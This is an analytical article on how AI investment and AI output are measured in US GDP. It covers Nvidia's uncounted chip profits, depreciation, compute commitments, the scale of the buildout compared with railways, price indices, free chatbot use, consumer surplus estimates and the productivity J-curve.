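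Knightley also attributes the entire rise in financial assets to AI. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Applying that share to the 0.44 figure gives a little under 0.2 points a year, not far from Goldman's 0.25. Bigot and Espic's estimate for 2025 looks much larger, but it covers gains in household wealth from every source. According to Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), they attribute about half of that year's 2% consumption growth to higher wealth. That is about two-thirds of a point of GDP growth.

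How much people spend from each extra dollar of stock wealth depends heavily on who owns the shares. Knightley cites a Federal Reserve paper in which the richest fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else spends about 7.5 cents. The richest fifth hold most of the wealth, so a large gain in share prices raises spending fairly little.

If the data center boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, GDP growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, according to Furman's model.

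### Nvidia's missing profit

The claim that AI investment adds little to GDP because the hardware is foreign depends on how statisticians record Nvidia, whose chips are designed in America and made by foreign firms. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that GDP misses most of the company's profit on these chips. In its example, Nvidia pays contractors in Asia $10,000 to make a chip, then sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company that builds servers. That company sells the chip, inside a server, to an American data center for $50,000.

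| Per chip | If GDP counted Nvidia's sale | What GDP records |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data center's owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports, net of what Nvidia paid contractors | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports of the server | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Change in GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

Nvidia added $30,000 of value in the US. The import price includes that $30,000, so the accounts subtract it, but they never add it as an export because the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it. By contrast, when Apple sells an iPhone in the US, it imports the phone at the price it paid the manufacturer and adds its markup in the US, so GDP counts the markup.

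Epoch AI looked for the missing $30,000 in four parts of the trade statistics and did not find it in any of them. Goods exports are measured from customs records, and the chip never passes through American customs. Exports of intellectual property include payments for the use of American designs, but Nvidia pays its contractors rather than charging them for the designs. Service exports don't apply because Nvidia sells a physical product. "Merchanting", in which a firm buys goods abroad and resells them abroad, requires the goods to stay in the same condition, and Nvidia's contractors turn bare silicon into packaged chips before they are resold. The US counts the cost of designing a chip as investment in R&D but leaves out the income that the design later earns.

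No public statistic measures the gap, so Epoch AI used Nvidia's operating profit as a stand-in. It removed one-off charges related to the H20 chip, counted only the profit Nvidia books in the US, and matched the company's financial quarters to calendar quarters. In 2025 the gap averaged about $30 billion a quarter. Because the gap keeps widening, GDP growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points higher than the official figures. That is a large correction, given that growth in the second quarter was 1.5%.

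The gap has probably widened since. Nvidia's operating profit was $77.5 billion in the three months to October 2026. If it roughly doubled in a year, as revenue did, the increase is about $155 billion at an annual rate, or half a percent of GDP, though Nvidia books part of it abroad. Epoch AI also calculates that if Nvidia's exponential growth continues, the error could reach almost 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028. Investors who valued Nvidia at $3.6 trillion in November evidently did not expect that growth to continue.

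When Epoch AI presented its analysis to the BEA, the agency replied that recording trade by change of ownership is "more challenging than recognizing transactions on a cross-border basis", since customs forms do not cover goods that never cross the American border. It did not dispute the gap or comment on its size. International guidelines already call for counting such sales as exports. The BEA considered the change in 2014 but did not plan to adopt it, partly because of the data and partly because of objections that counting overseas production would undermine efforts to promote US manufacturing. The 2025 version of the guidelines is more explicit, but the BEA took five years to implement the previous update. Taiwan does follow the rule and counts only what Nvidia pays Taiwanese firms, so Nvidia's profit on these chips is missing from every country's GDP.

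The US statistics do include Nvidia's profit in gross domestic income, which adds up incomes instead of spending and in principle should equal GDP. But gross domestic income has its own errors. It was 0.9% lower than GDP in early 2026 despite including that profit, so the difference between the two doesn't help measure the gap.

Operating profit is an imperfect stand-in because Nvidia may import some chips at cost, in which case the US accounts already include its profit on them. Epoch AI's figure also covers chips that end up in data centers outside the US. Including the profit on those chips is correct for GDP, since Nvidia designed them in the US too, but not all of the 0.3 points are a return on American AI investment. Adding the 0.3 points to Goldman's 0.1 gives about 0.4 points of growth a year from building AI infrastructure around the world.

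According to Fortune (2025), Goldman Sachs had earlier estimated from company revenues that AI had added $160 billion to American output since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. It estimated that official GDP included only $45 billion of this, or about 0.1 points a year.

### Investment and productivity

GDP counts investment at cost, so a data center that never finds a customer adds as much in the year it is built as an equally expensive one that is full from the first day. Some of the spending may also reflect tax incentives rather than beliefs about AI. In 2025 Congress restored a tax rule that lets companies write off the full cost of equipment immediately, and Hatzius expects business investment to slow as that boost fades.

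When spending does reflect such beliefs, the people who approve it are guessing. Carpinelli and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that after demand has grown about 1,000% a year for two years, it is nearly impossible to make a useful forecast for the next year. Companies could build too many data centers or too few, and GDP would count the construction the same way.

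A boom in imported servers can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose the servers raise the country's capital growth by half a percentage point, capital earns 40% of income, and output does not yet respond. By the formula for total factor productivity (TFP) in the first section, measured TFP growth is then 0.2 percentage points lower than it would have been. It recovers only when the servers produce something that GDP counts.

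Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, can therefore credit AI investment with 65% of growth while also publishing Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data*. He has written that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to companies outside the technology sector. His evidence, as Lichtenberg reports it, is that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins are rising at seven large technology companies but flat at the other companies in the S&P 500. Margins can miss gains from AI that competition passes on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence, though an average over hundreds of firms could hide gains at the few that use AI heavily. Hatzius expects the investment to eventually raise productivity and profits. Furman thinks a small effect on productivity has already begun ("If you squint, you can see signs of it"), but he calls the signs debatable and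 leaves them out of his 0.3% figure.

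## How do AI spending, capacity and depreciation differ?

GDP records the purchase of a chip in a single quarter, but the chip works for years afterwards. Investment figures therefore don't show how many chips are running, and neither do announcements, which often cover spending that won't happen for a decade.

A hypothetical firm spends $100 million a year on chips that each last exactly four years. It has announced that it will spend $1 billion over ten years, and it rents out each $100 million of chips for $40 million a year. The table is in millions of dollars.

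| Year | Spending | Working chips, at cost | Rent | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 40 | +100 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 160 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 160 | 0 |

In year 5, a journalist could correctly report that the firm has committed $1 billion, spends $100 million a year, owns chips that cost $400 million, or sells $160 million of computing a year.

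Investment adds to GDP growth only when it rises. If the chips are made domestically, this spending raises growth in year 1 and adds nothing after that, even though the firm's capacity quadruples by year 4. The rent, by contrast, adds to growth until year 4 if final users pay it.

The general rule for a stock of equipment is

K(next) = (1 − δ)K + I

K is the stock now, I is the next year's spending, and δ is the share of the stock that wears out or goes out of use in a year. With δ at 25% and I at 100, the stock grows from 100 to 175, 231 and 273, and continues towards 400. It grows more slowly than in the table because under this rule a quarter of all chips, including new ones, go out of use each year. The stock stops growing when the yearly loss equals the new spending, at K = I/δ. If chips lasted two years instead of four, δ would be 50%, and the same spending would sustain a stock of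 only 200.

### Chips sold and capacity to run agents

Dollars are also a poor unit for capacity, because newer chips do more work per dollar. If each year's chips do 40% more work per dollar than the last year's, the firm's computing power rises by 40% between years 4 and 5, even though the dollar value of its stock stays flat.

Two Epoch AI estimates show how much growth figures depend on what is measured. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A reader who misses the word "New" would take the title as a claim about all the chips in the world. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, counting every chip sold to date, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

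Only a little of the difference comes from one estimate being a flow and the other a stock. If sales grew sixfold a year until the end of 2023 and 2.5-fold a year after that, and nobody retired any chips, total computing power grew about 2.7-fold in the year to mid-2026. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from the units. Computing power is the number of calculations chips can do per second, while the second estimate is of how much agent work they can run, which also depends on things like memory. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth largely to newer chips and expects the pace to slow.

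### Commitments and the years they cover

Rijo reports that Anthropic's filing of 2 November put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. This is 195 times the company's 2025 revenue and 11 times its October run rate, but both ratios compare payments spread over almost two decades with a single year of sales.

A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the dates. The last two rows below are calculated by subtraction.

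| Period | Due ($bn) | Per year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The first year's payments are a little less than the October run rate of $81 billion, but nearly double what Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter. The payments will be hard to meet from late 2027 to 2030, when the company will owe about 44% more each year than it now earns, before staff costs. Dividing the total evenly over the whole period gives $47 billion a year, which understates what is due in those years. Anthropic needs to grow a lot to meet its commitments, but far less than 195-fold.

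Commitments also differ in how binding they are. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, under a deal that either company can end with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore bound to pay only about $3.75 billion at any given time.

Meta's Hyperion data center shows how a company's balance sheet can leave out obligations for AI capacity. A joint venture owns the project, which cost about $30 billion, and has borrowed $27 billion against it. Meta rents it under five consecutive four-year leases. At the end of each lease, Meta must either renew or pay a guarantee that protects the lenders. Accounting rules don't require Meta to put either obligation on its balance sheet unless its probability reaches 70%. Neither reaches that threshold, so both are left off, even though Meta must do one or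 the other. The finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum" in an interview that 许 translated in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍* ("The largest investment boom in history").

Leasing also affects annual capital expenditure. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* puts the 2025 capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion, or 1.31% of US GDP, excluding leases. This figure understates what is being built for these companies. It could also overstate AI investment in the US, because the companies build abroad and buy things other than AI equipment.

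### The $10.3 trillion projection

Planned data center capacity can far exceed working capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data center campus with one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), the paper's central scenario has about 183 gigawatts starting up in the US between 2025 and 2032, about a third of the total. Another 117 gigawatts start up later, and 227 gigawatts (43%) never do.

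The scenario requires $10.3 trillion of investment over the eight years. Dividing that by 183 gigawatts gives $56 billion per gigawatt, well above $41 billion. Part of the money goes to campuses that open after 2032, and Van Nieuwerburgh assumes costs rise by 4% a year.

In autumn 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a chart based on this projection. The total is about a third of one year's American GDP, but the spending is spread over eight years, so the useful figure is the average of 3.6% of GDP a year. The Journal reported that average, but it also wrote that "Never before has the U.S. economy been so dependent" on a single industry's construction (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*). That claim is about the present, while the average mostly describes future spending. The technology critic Zitron (2026) objects in *How Has AI Changed The Economy?* that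 six of the chart's eight years are estimates.

Zitron prefers another number from the same article, Goldman Sachs's projection that AI investment in the US will reach 1.9% of GDP in 2026. If 2025 was about 1.3% and 2026 is 1.9%, the other six years have to average about 4.3% for the whole period to average 3.6%. That is possible. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five big companies' capital expenditure will roughly double in 2026, to more than $800 billion, but also that it will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Further growth at that pace would require a lot of outside funding.

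The March 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper multiplied 200 gigawatts by $41 billion per gigawatt to project a total of $8.2 trillion, an average of 2.8% of GDP. By September, the projected average had risen to 3.6%. Changing the assumed rate of economic growth has a smaller effect. In the interview, Van Nieuwerburgh says that even real growth of 4% a year would only lower the September average to about 3%.

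### Comparisons with railways and public projects

How AI compares with the American railway boom depends almost entirely on which figures we divide.

| What is compared | Railways | AI | AI ÷ railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in today's dollars | $173 billion, 1870–1890 | $10.3 trillion, 2025–2032 | 60 |
| Average yearly share of GDP | 2.24% | 3.63% | 1.6 |
| Yearly shares added up over the boom | 45% | 29% | 0.6 |
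| Share of GDP in one year | 6.0%, 1870 | 1.6%, 2024 | 0.3 |
| Average yearly share, without trains or computers | 2.24% | 1.2% | 0.5 |

The figures in the first row and the shares of GDP come from *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (Henderson, 2026). The factor of 60 mostly reflects how much larger the economy is now. The railways cost $4.3 billion in the money of the time, when annual GDP was about $10 billion.

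The 6.0% comes from *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?* by the investor Tunguz (2025), which ranks past projects by their most expensive year. This method is consistent for finished projects, but AI spending has not peaked, so the ranking compares other booms at their peak with AI before its peak. The AI figure is also doubtful. Tunguz puts AI infrastructure spending at $500 billion in 2024, while Carpinelli and colleagues count $245 billion of capital expenditure of all kinds by the large technology companies that year. The largest entry, World War II at 37.8% of GDP, is defence spending, which includes much besides investment.

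Comparing a multi-year total with a single peak year is especially misleading. Tunguz's table lists the Apollo program at $59 billion in today's dollars, but that figure covers only 1966. Dividing the total cost of the AI buildout by it would wrongly suggest that the buildout will cost as much as 175 Apollo programs. As a share of GDP, AI investment in 2026 is a little under three times Apollo spending in 1966 (1.9% versus 0.7%).

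Another error is to compare an average with a peak. Columbia Business School wrote that AI investment averaging 2.8% of GDP would be larger than the railway boom "at its peak", but Van Nieuwerburgh says railway investment passed 4% of GDP in some years. The AI figure would be larger than the railway boom's average, not its peak.

The last row of the table corrects for a difference in coverage. The railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, as Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledges, but the AI figure includes chips and other computing equipment, which make up about two-thirds of the cost of a campus. Without that equipment, the AI buildout averages about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railways' share. Adding trains to the railway figure would be a better correction, but the historical series doesn't include them.

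Even the averages for past booms are uncertain. Between the March and September versions of the paper, the average fell from 1.1% to 0.5% for electrification and from 1.6% to 1.1% for interstate highways, and rose from 0.8% to 1.1% for telecoms. Van Nieuwerburgh cautions that the historical estimates don't all use the same basis. I would put most weight on actual spending as a yearly share of GDP. On that measure, AI in 2026, at 1.9%, is clearly ahead of the telecoms boom and a bit below the railway average.

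### How long AI chips last

Railway track carried trains for decades, but nobody expects AI chips to last that long. The dispute is over whether they stay useful long enough to earn back their cost. Critics, including the economist Paul Krugman and the investor Jim Chanos, both cited by Carpinelli and colleagues, point out that better chips keep making older ones obsolete. Heat may also wear chips out early.

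The critics' concern is partly about accounting. A company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use it, so assuming a longer life lowers the yearly cost and raises reported profit. If two-thirds of the big five's $800 billion in 2026 goes on computing equipment, the yearly charge is $89 billion over six years or $178 billion over three. The assumed life alone would change reported profits by $89 billion a year. If the chips don't last as long as assumed, the companies have to recognise the remaining cost later, perhaps all at once.

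Carpinelli and colleagues reply that a short life does little harm if the equipment pays for itself quickly. Their rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million with its share of the data center, rents for at least $6.6 million a year at list prices and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. The payback period is then

4.5 ÷ (6.6 − 0.2) ≈ 0.7 years

They call it about one year to allow for company overheads, cloud software costs, idle time, broken chips and discounts on long contracts, which the sum omits. Extra charges for storage and networking would have the opposite effect. They say these factors "should not radically change the estimate", but some plausible values do change it. In the table, operating costs stay the same and rents fall each year as better chips come out.

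| Price actually paid | Share of the time rented | Yearly fall in rent | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | 100% | None | 0.7 years |
| Half of list | 80% | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 30% of list | 80% | 30% | Never |

In the middle case the owner still makes money on chips that last three years. In the last case even chips that last forever don't repay their cost, because the rent eventually drops below the cost of running them. So the argument about chip lifetimes is largely about future rents.

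Computing capacity seems to be much cheaper on long contracts than at list prices. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade for up to five gigawatts of Amazon's capacity. If Anthropic uses half of that on average, it pays about $4 billion per gigawatt each year. A gigawatt holds roughly 5,850 Nvidia racks, which would rent for about $39 billion a year at list prices. This comparison is very rough, since the $100 billion is a minimum, the five gigawatts are a maximum, and Amazon may use cheaper chips than Nvidia's. But these factors alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, and I doubt that capacity on contracts like this one pays for itself in a year.

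Carpinelli and colleagues have better arguments about chip lifetimes. Older chips can move to less demanding work when new ones arrive, and slower progress in chipmaking may lengthen the replacement cycle. They also note that data centers were running close to full capacity at the time. Computing was still scarce in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic paid well above its long-term rates for short-term capacity. These points don't establish how much revenue a chip bought in 2026 will generate in 2030, when far more capacity should exist.

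### Output after replacing worn-out chips

Replacement matters for the whole economy as well as for the owners. Net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, is closer than GDP to what a country can consume without running down its capital. The next table uses the earlier example of the firm that spends 100 a year on chips. It assumes that the chips are made domestically, final users pay the rent, and each batch loses a quarter of its value every year.

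| Year | Added to GDP (spending + rent) | Wear on chips | Added to net output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 25 | 115 |
| 2 | 180 | 50 | 130 |
| 3 | 220 | 75 | 145 |
| 4 | 260 | 100 | 160 |
| 5 | 260 | 100 | 160 |

Between years 1 and 4, the firm's contribution to GDP grows by 120, but its contribution to net output grows by only 45. From year 4, all of the spending replaces old chips, and GDP still counts it in full. If the firm had bought equipment that lasts 40 years, depreciation in year 4 would be 10 instead of 100, and its contribution to net output would have grown by about 113, almost as much as its contribution to GDP.

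Depreciation equals δK, the depreciation rate times the capital stock. The AI buildout raises both, because it adds capital and shifts the country towards equipment that depreciates faster. GDP grows faster than net output only while depreciation is rising as a share of GDP. In the example, that period ends in year 4.

In the US, GDP could grow faster than net output for some time. In Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario, spending on computing equipment would be about 2.4% of GDP a year. If the equipment lasts four years, its depreciation would exceed 2% of GDP by 2032, up from a fraction of a percent now, and until then GDP would grow about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than net output. That gap is as large as some estimates of AI's entire contribution to growth.

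A $3 million rack of chips imported from Mexico adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, but its depreciation lowers net output by $750,000 a year for four years. The country gains only if the computing is worth more than that after running costs, as it clearly was at 2025 rents. But Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centers to add much less to net income than to gross income over a long period, because their owners have to keep buying replacements, and much of that money will go to suppliers abroad.

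## Why might GDP miss much of what AI produces?

GDP can overstate the gains from the data center boom because it counts every replacement of a worn-out chip as output, but it can also leave out much of what the chips do. Someone who asks a free chatbot to explain a lease pays nothing, so the accounts record no sale. Economists have proposed several other ways GDP could miss AI's contribution. Some make GDP too low, while others only credit the output to a different industry or change when it appears.

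### Falling prices

Suppose an AI lab cuts its prices 13-fold in a year and its customers use ten times as much. Its revenue then falls by 23%, to 10/13 of what it was, although the lab produces ten times as much.

In Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess over three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

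The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls at widely varying rates. It fell 7–10-fold a year on games and 16–19-fold on mathematics. The rate is 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a level of performance, but only 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

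A test score also leaves out the retries and human checking that a finished piece of work may need. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that prices have fallen partly because investors cover the labs' losses. If so, part of the 13-fold fall in prices would reflect a subsidy rather than an improvement in the technology.

### How a price index turns revenue into output

Statisticians can count tonnes of steel, but they have no natural unit for legal advice or AI. In many services they therefore infer real output from revenue:

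growth factor of real output = growth factor of revenue ÷ growth factor of prices

The result then depends on the price index, which has to follow a product of constant quality. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) gives the example of computers, whose consumer price index fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. That drop measures how much less a machine with the features of a standard 2005 computer would have cost, not how much less shoppers spent on a computer.

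The next table applies four price indices to the lab whose revenue fell by 23%. The 5% is an assumption about what a general software index might show. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, a BEA working paper by Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), used 41% as the yearly fall in the price of AI-created content, relative to prices in general, for 2022 to 2025.

| Price index | Yearly fall in price | Real output |
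|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0% | −23% |
| General software | 5% | −19% |
| BEA working paper | 41% | +30% |
| Roodman and Bye | 92% (13-fold) | +900% |

The same AI sales could count as a shrinking business or a tenfold expansion, depending on the price index used to adjust them. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) write in *Measuring the AI Economy* that a quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year counts as an outlier in official statistics, even for fast-moving technologies such as semiconductors. Their own price index for inference, which means running models for users, falls by 94% a year. They took the cheapest model in each performance tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that prices per token (roughly a word fragment) fell 35-fold a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, and adjusting for this reduced the fall to 16-fold, or 94%.

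### Chaining

Even with a perfect price index, statisticians have to decide how much weight to give AI in total output. Suppose an economy sells final users ordinary goods worth 99.5 and AI worth 0.5. The next year, ordinary goods stay the same, while AI use grows tenfold and its price falls to one-thirteenth.

| Method | Growth of real GDP |
|---|---|
| First-year prices | 4.5% |
| Second-year prices | 0.35% |
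| Average of the two, one yearly step | 2.4% |
| Average of the two, four quarterly steps | 1.1% |

At first-year prices, the second year's AI is worth 5 instead of 0.5, which adds 4.5 to GDP. At second-year prices, the AI sector is tiny in both years, so its growth barely raises GDP. A Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two results, √(1.045 × 1.0035) ≈ 1.024. Chaining calculates growth between neighbouring periods using those periods' own prices, then multiplies the results. Prices change less within shorter steps, so the two methods give closer results, which makes the quarterly figure the most reliable in the table.

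Korinek and McKelvey calculate what they call "AI GDP" with a chained Fisher index, the type used for American GDP. They imagine the AI sector as an island that imports electricity and labour, exports answers and invests in new models. By this definition, AI GDP was about $251 billion in 2025, up 145% in a year in current prices and about 2,660% in real terms.

At those real growth rates, the island's 2025 output is worth $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, about as much as the whole US economy produces. But people asked for that many answers only because the price had collapsed, and at 2023 prices they would have bought a small fraction of them. The $31 trillion therefore doesn't mean that AI did as much as everyone else in the country combined.

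Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI's improvement could have raised real GDP growth by up to 4 percentage points in 2025, if all the quality gains had passed into final products. A calculation from their inference figures gives a result close to that with one yearly step, but only about 1.5 points with quarterly steps, so the upper bound looks too high even on its own assumptions.

Missing a fall in the price of AI makes measured real GDP too low only when the buyer is a final user, such as a household. If a law firm buys AI software as an input and statisticians miss a fall in its price, they understate the software maker's real output and the law firm's real inputs by the same amount, so the errors cancel in GDP. In that case, real GDP depends on the price index for legal services. If contracts become twice as thorough at the same price and that index doesn't reflect the improvement,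 measured real GDP is too low, however accurately statisticians measure the price of AI.

### Free use

Suppose a lab offers a free chatbot and pays a cloud firm $10 million for the computing to run it. The cloud firm's value added rises by $10 million. The lab's falls by $10 million because it has a cost but no revenue from the chatbot, so GDP stays the same even though households have used the service.

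Nakamura and colleagues correct for this by treating free content as barter. Users receive a service and in return look at advertisements, hand over data or become potential paying customers. The researchers value the service at what it cost to provide, so household use of the chatbot would add $10 million to GDP. Business use would add nothing, because it is an intermediate input.

Counting free content this way adds 0.22 percentage points a year to real GDP growth from 2022 to 2025, compared with 0.09 points from 1995 to 2022. Nakamura and colleagues think AI probably explains the increase. But the 0.22 points include all free content, including television, podcasts and company websites, and they stress that the estimate depends on strong assumptions about prices. Over 2015–2025, free content added only 0.03 points a year to nominal growth and 0.15 to real growth, so most of the effect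 on real growth comes from the price indices.

### What users would want in return for giving it up

The price of a service is a poor measure of what it is worth to its users. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Suppose three people value a chatbot at $50, $20 and $5 a month. At a price of $10, the first two subscribe, so revenue is $20 and consumer surplus is $40 + $10 = $50. If the chatbot becomes free, all three use it and surplus rises to $75. Revenue falls to zero, which lowers GDP by $20 a month even though everyone except the seller gains.

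To estimate the surplus from generative AI, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. The survey asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum of money, which the researchers drew at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers they fitted a curve showing what share of users would refuse each amount. The area under that curve, up to $500, is the average compensation that users require:

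average value = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ (share who refuse $p) dp ≈ $124.50 a month

Multiplying the average monthly value per user by 115.3 million users and 12 months gives about $172 billion a year. The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's web page updating the estimate, puts it at $183 billion in July 2026. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest increase came from new users. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024. Four leading companies had about $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI that year.

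The average value users place on AI depends heavily on a minority who value it highly. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11 or less, under a tenth of the average, while 12% refused even $500. Nearly half of the area under a curve that matches the reported median and average comes from values above $200 a month. Raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 would raise the total by about 60%, to roughly $275 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative, which is right if people meant their answers. But the same curve implies that about 17% would refuse $500, compared with the 12% who did, so it may already overstate the highest values.

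The choices in this survey were also hypothetical, so nobody lost access to ChatGPT or gave up real money by refusing $200. Participants in other experiments, described by Brynjolfsson (2025), faced real consequences for their choices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could bias the results, but argue that the bias is probably similar in each wave, so the growth is more informative than the level. That seems reasonable for the average. The median is less reliable, since the paper gives its 2025 value as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.

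There is also a risk of double counting, because the survey question covers every use of AI and 49% of respondents use it for work. If someone wants $300 to give up AI because it helps them keep a well-paid job, GDP already includes part of that value through their wages and their employer's output.

GDP leaves out the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. This is true of every product, including tap water and antibiotics, which are worth far more to their users than they pay. Even if the $172 billion estimate were perfect, adding it to GDP for AI alone would measure AI by a different standard from everything else.

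### When a free tool replaces a paid service

Suppose a family used to pay a translator $300 to translate some documents and now uses a free chatbot. This initially lowers household consumption and GDP by $300, although the family still gets its translation. A price index could in principle record this as the price of a translation falling to zero, but statisticians usually treat a translator and a chatbot as different products, so they record only that people buy fewer translations.

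The lasting effect on GDP depends on what people do next, as it did when an AI service replaced customer-service staff. GDP recovers if the family spends the $300 on something else and the translator finds equally productive work. If the money and the translator both stay idle, GDP stays lower, reflecting a real loss of employment but not the benefit from AI.

When a company uses a free AI tool instead of paying a translator $300, $300 of value added moves from the translator to the company and GDP doesn't change. The same switch can lower GDP when a household makes it.

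Nakamura and colleagues' figures show an earlier switch from paid to free products. Print advertising fell from 0.6% of American GDP in 1995 to almost nothing, while advertising-supported digital media grew from almost nothing to more than 1%. The websites that replaced newspaper classifieds and the Yellow Pages sold advertising, so GDP still counted some of their output, but a free chatbot funded by investors has neither a price nor an advertiser.

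### Business use

When businesses buy AI, most of the benefit should appear in GDP, but in the buyer's industry. If a retailer uses AI to manage its stock with less waste, the gain appears as higher profits in retailing or lower prices for shoppers. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, by Highfill and Samuels, uses BEA's industry accounts and finds that industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with competition passing the gains on. Lower prices raise measured real output as long as the price index for the final product captures them.

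GDP is more likely to miss gains from AI when output has no market price. Statisticians measure most government output by what it costs to produce. Suppose a permit office processes a million applications a year with staff who cost $100 million, then uses AI to process the same number for $60 million. Measured output drops by about 40%, although the public gets the same service.

GDP can also miss gains in the software that companies write for themselves. According to Brookings' *Counting AI*, statistical agencies often value this software by adding up what it cost to make, and adjust for prices with a generic software index. If coding tools let the same engineers write twice as much useful software, recorded investment hardly changes. The extra software may still add to GDP later, when it helps the company sell more. Sellers also add AI to existing products, such as office software, without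 raising the subscription price. The improvement counts as extra output only if the price index adjusts for quality.

### The productivity J-curve

Companies rarely get much from a new general-purpose technology without redesigning workflows, cleaning up data and retraining staff. For AI, Brookings also lists building prompt libraries and systems for evaluating models. This work is an investment, since it costs money now and pays off later, but company accounts and GDP mostly record it as a running cost. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

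Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making products and instead reorganise the firm around AI. In year 4 they return to their normal work, and from then on the firm produces 15% more each year than it did in year 1.

| Year | Output that GDP counts | Growth | Output including reorganisation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 100 | |
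| 2 | 90 | −10% | 100 | 0% |
| 3 | 90 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| 4 | 115 | +28% | 115 | +15% |
| 5 | 115 | 0% | 115 | 0% |

GDP misses ten units of investment in each of years 2 and 3. It then overstates growth in year 4, because it counts the ten workers' output again after leaving it out for two years. But even complete accounts would show no gain until year 4, because the delay comes from the technology itself. Soto and colleagues describe a similar order as usual for general-purpose technologies: better and cheaper technology comes first, then investment and adoption, and only then measurable productivity gains.

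For a whole economy, ignoring small differences in weights, the effect on total factor productivity (TFP) is

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − u(g_U − g_Y) + νg_N

u is the share of total output that goes into uncounted investment, g_U is that investment's growth rate, and g_Y is the growth rate of measured output. N is the stock of uncounted capital, such as better routines and trained staff. It grows at rate g_N and earns a share ν of income. Early on, uncounted investment grows much faster than output, so the second term pulls measured productivity down. Later the investment levels off, and the capital it built makes productivity look better than it is.

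The J-curve is hard to test while it is happening. A firm with disappointing results from AI could be at the bottom of the curve, or AI could be of little use to it, and its accounts would look the same in both cases.

### Is the missing output large?

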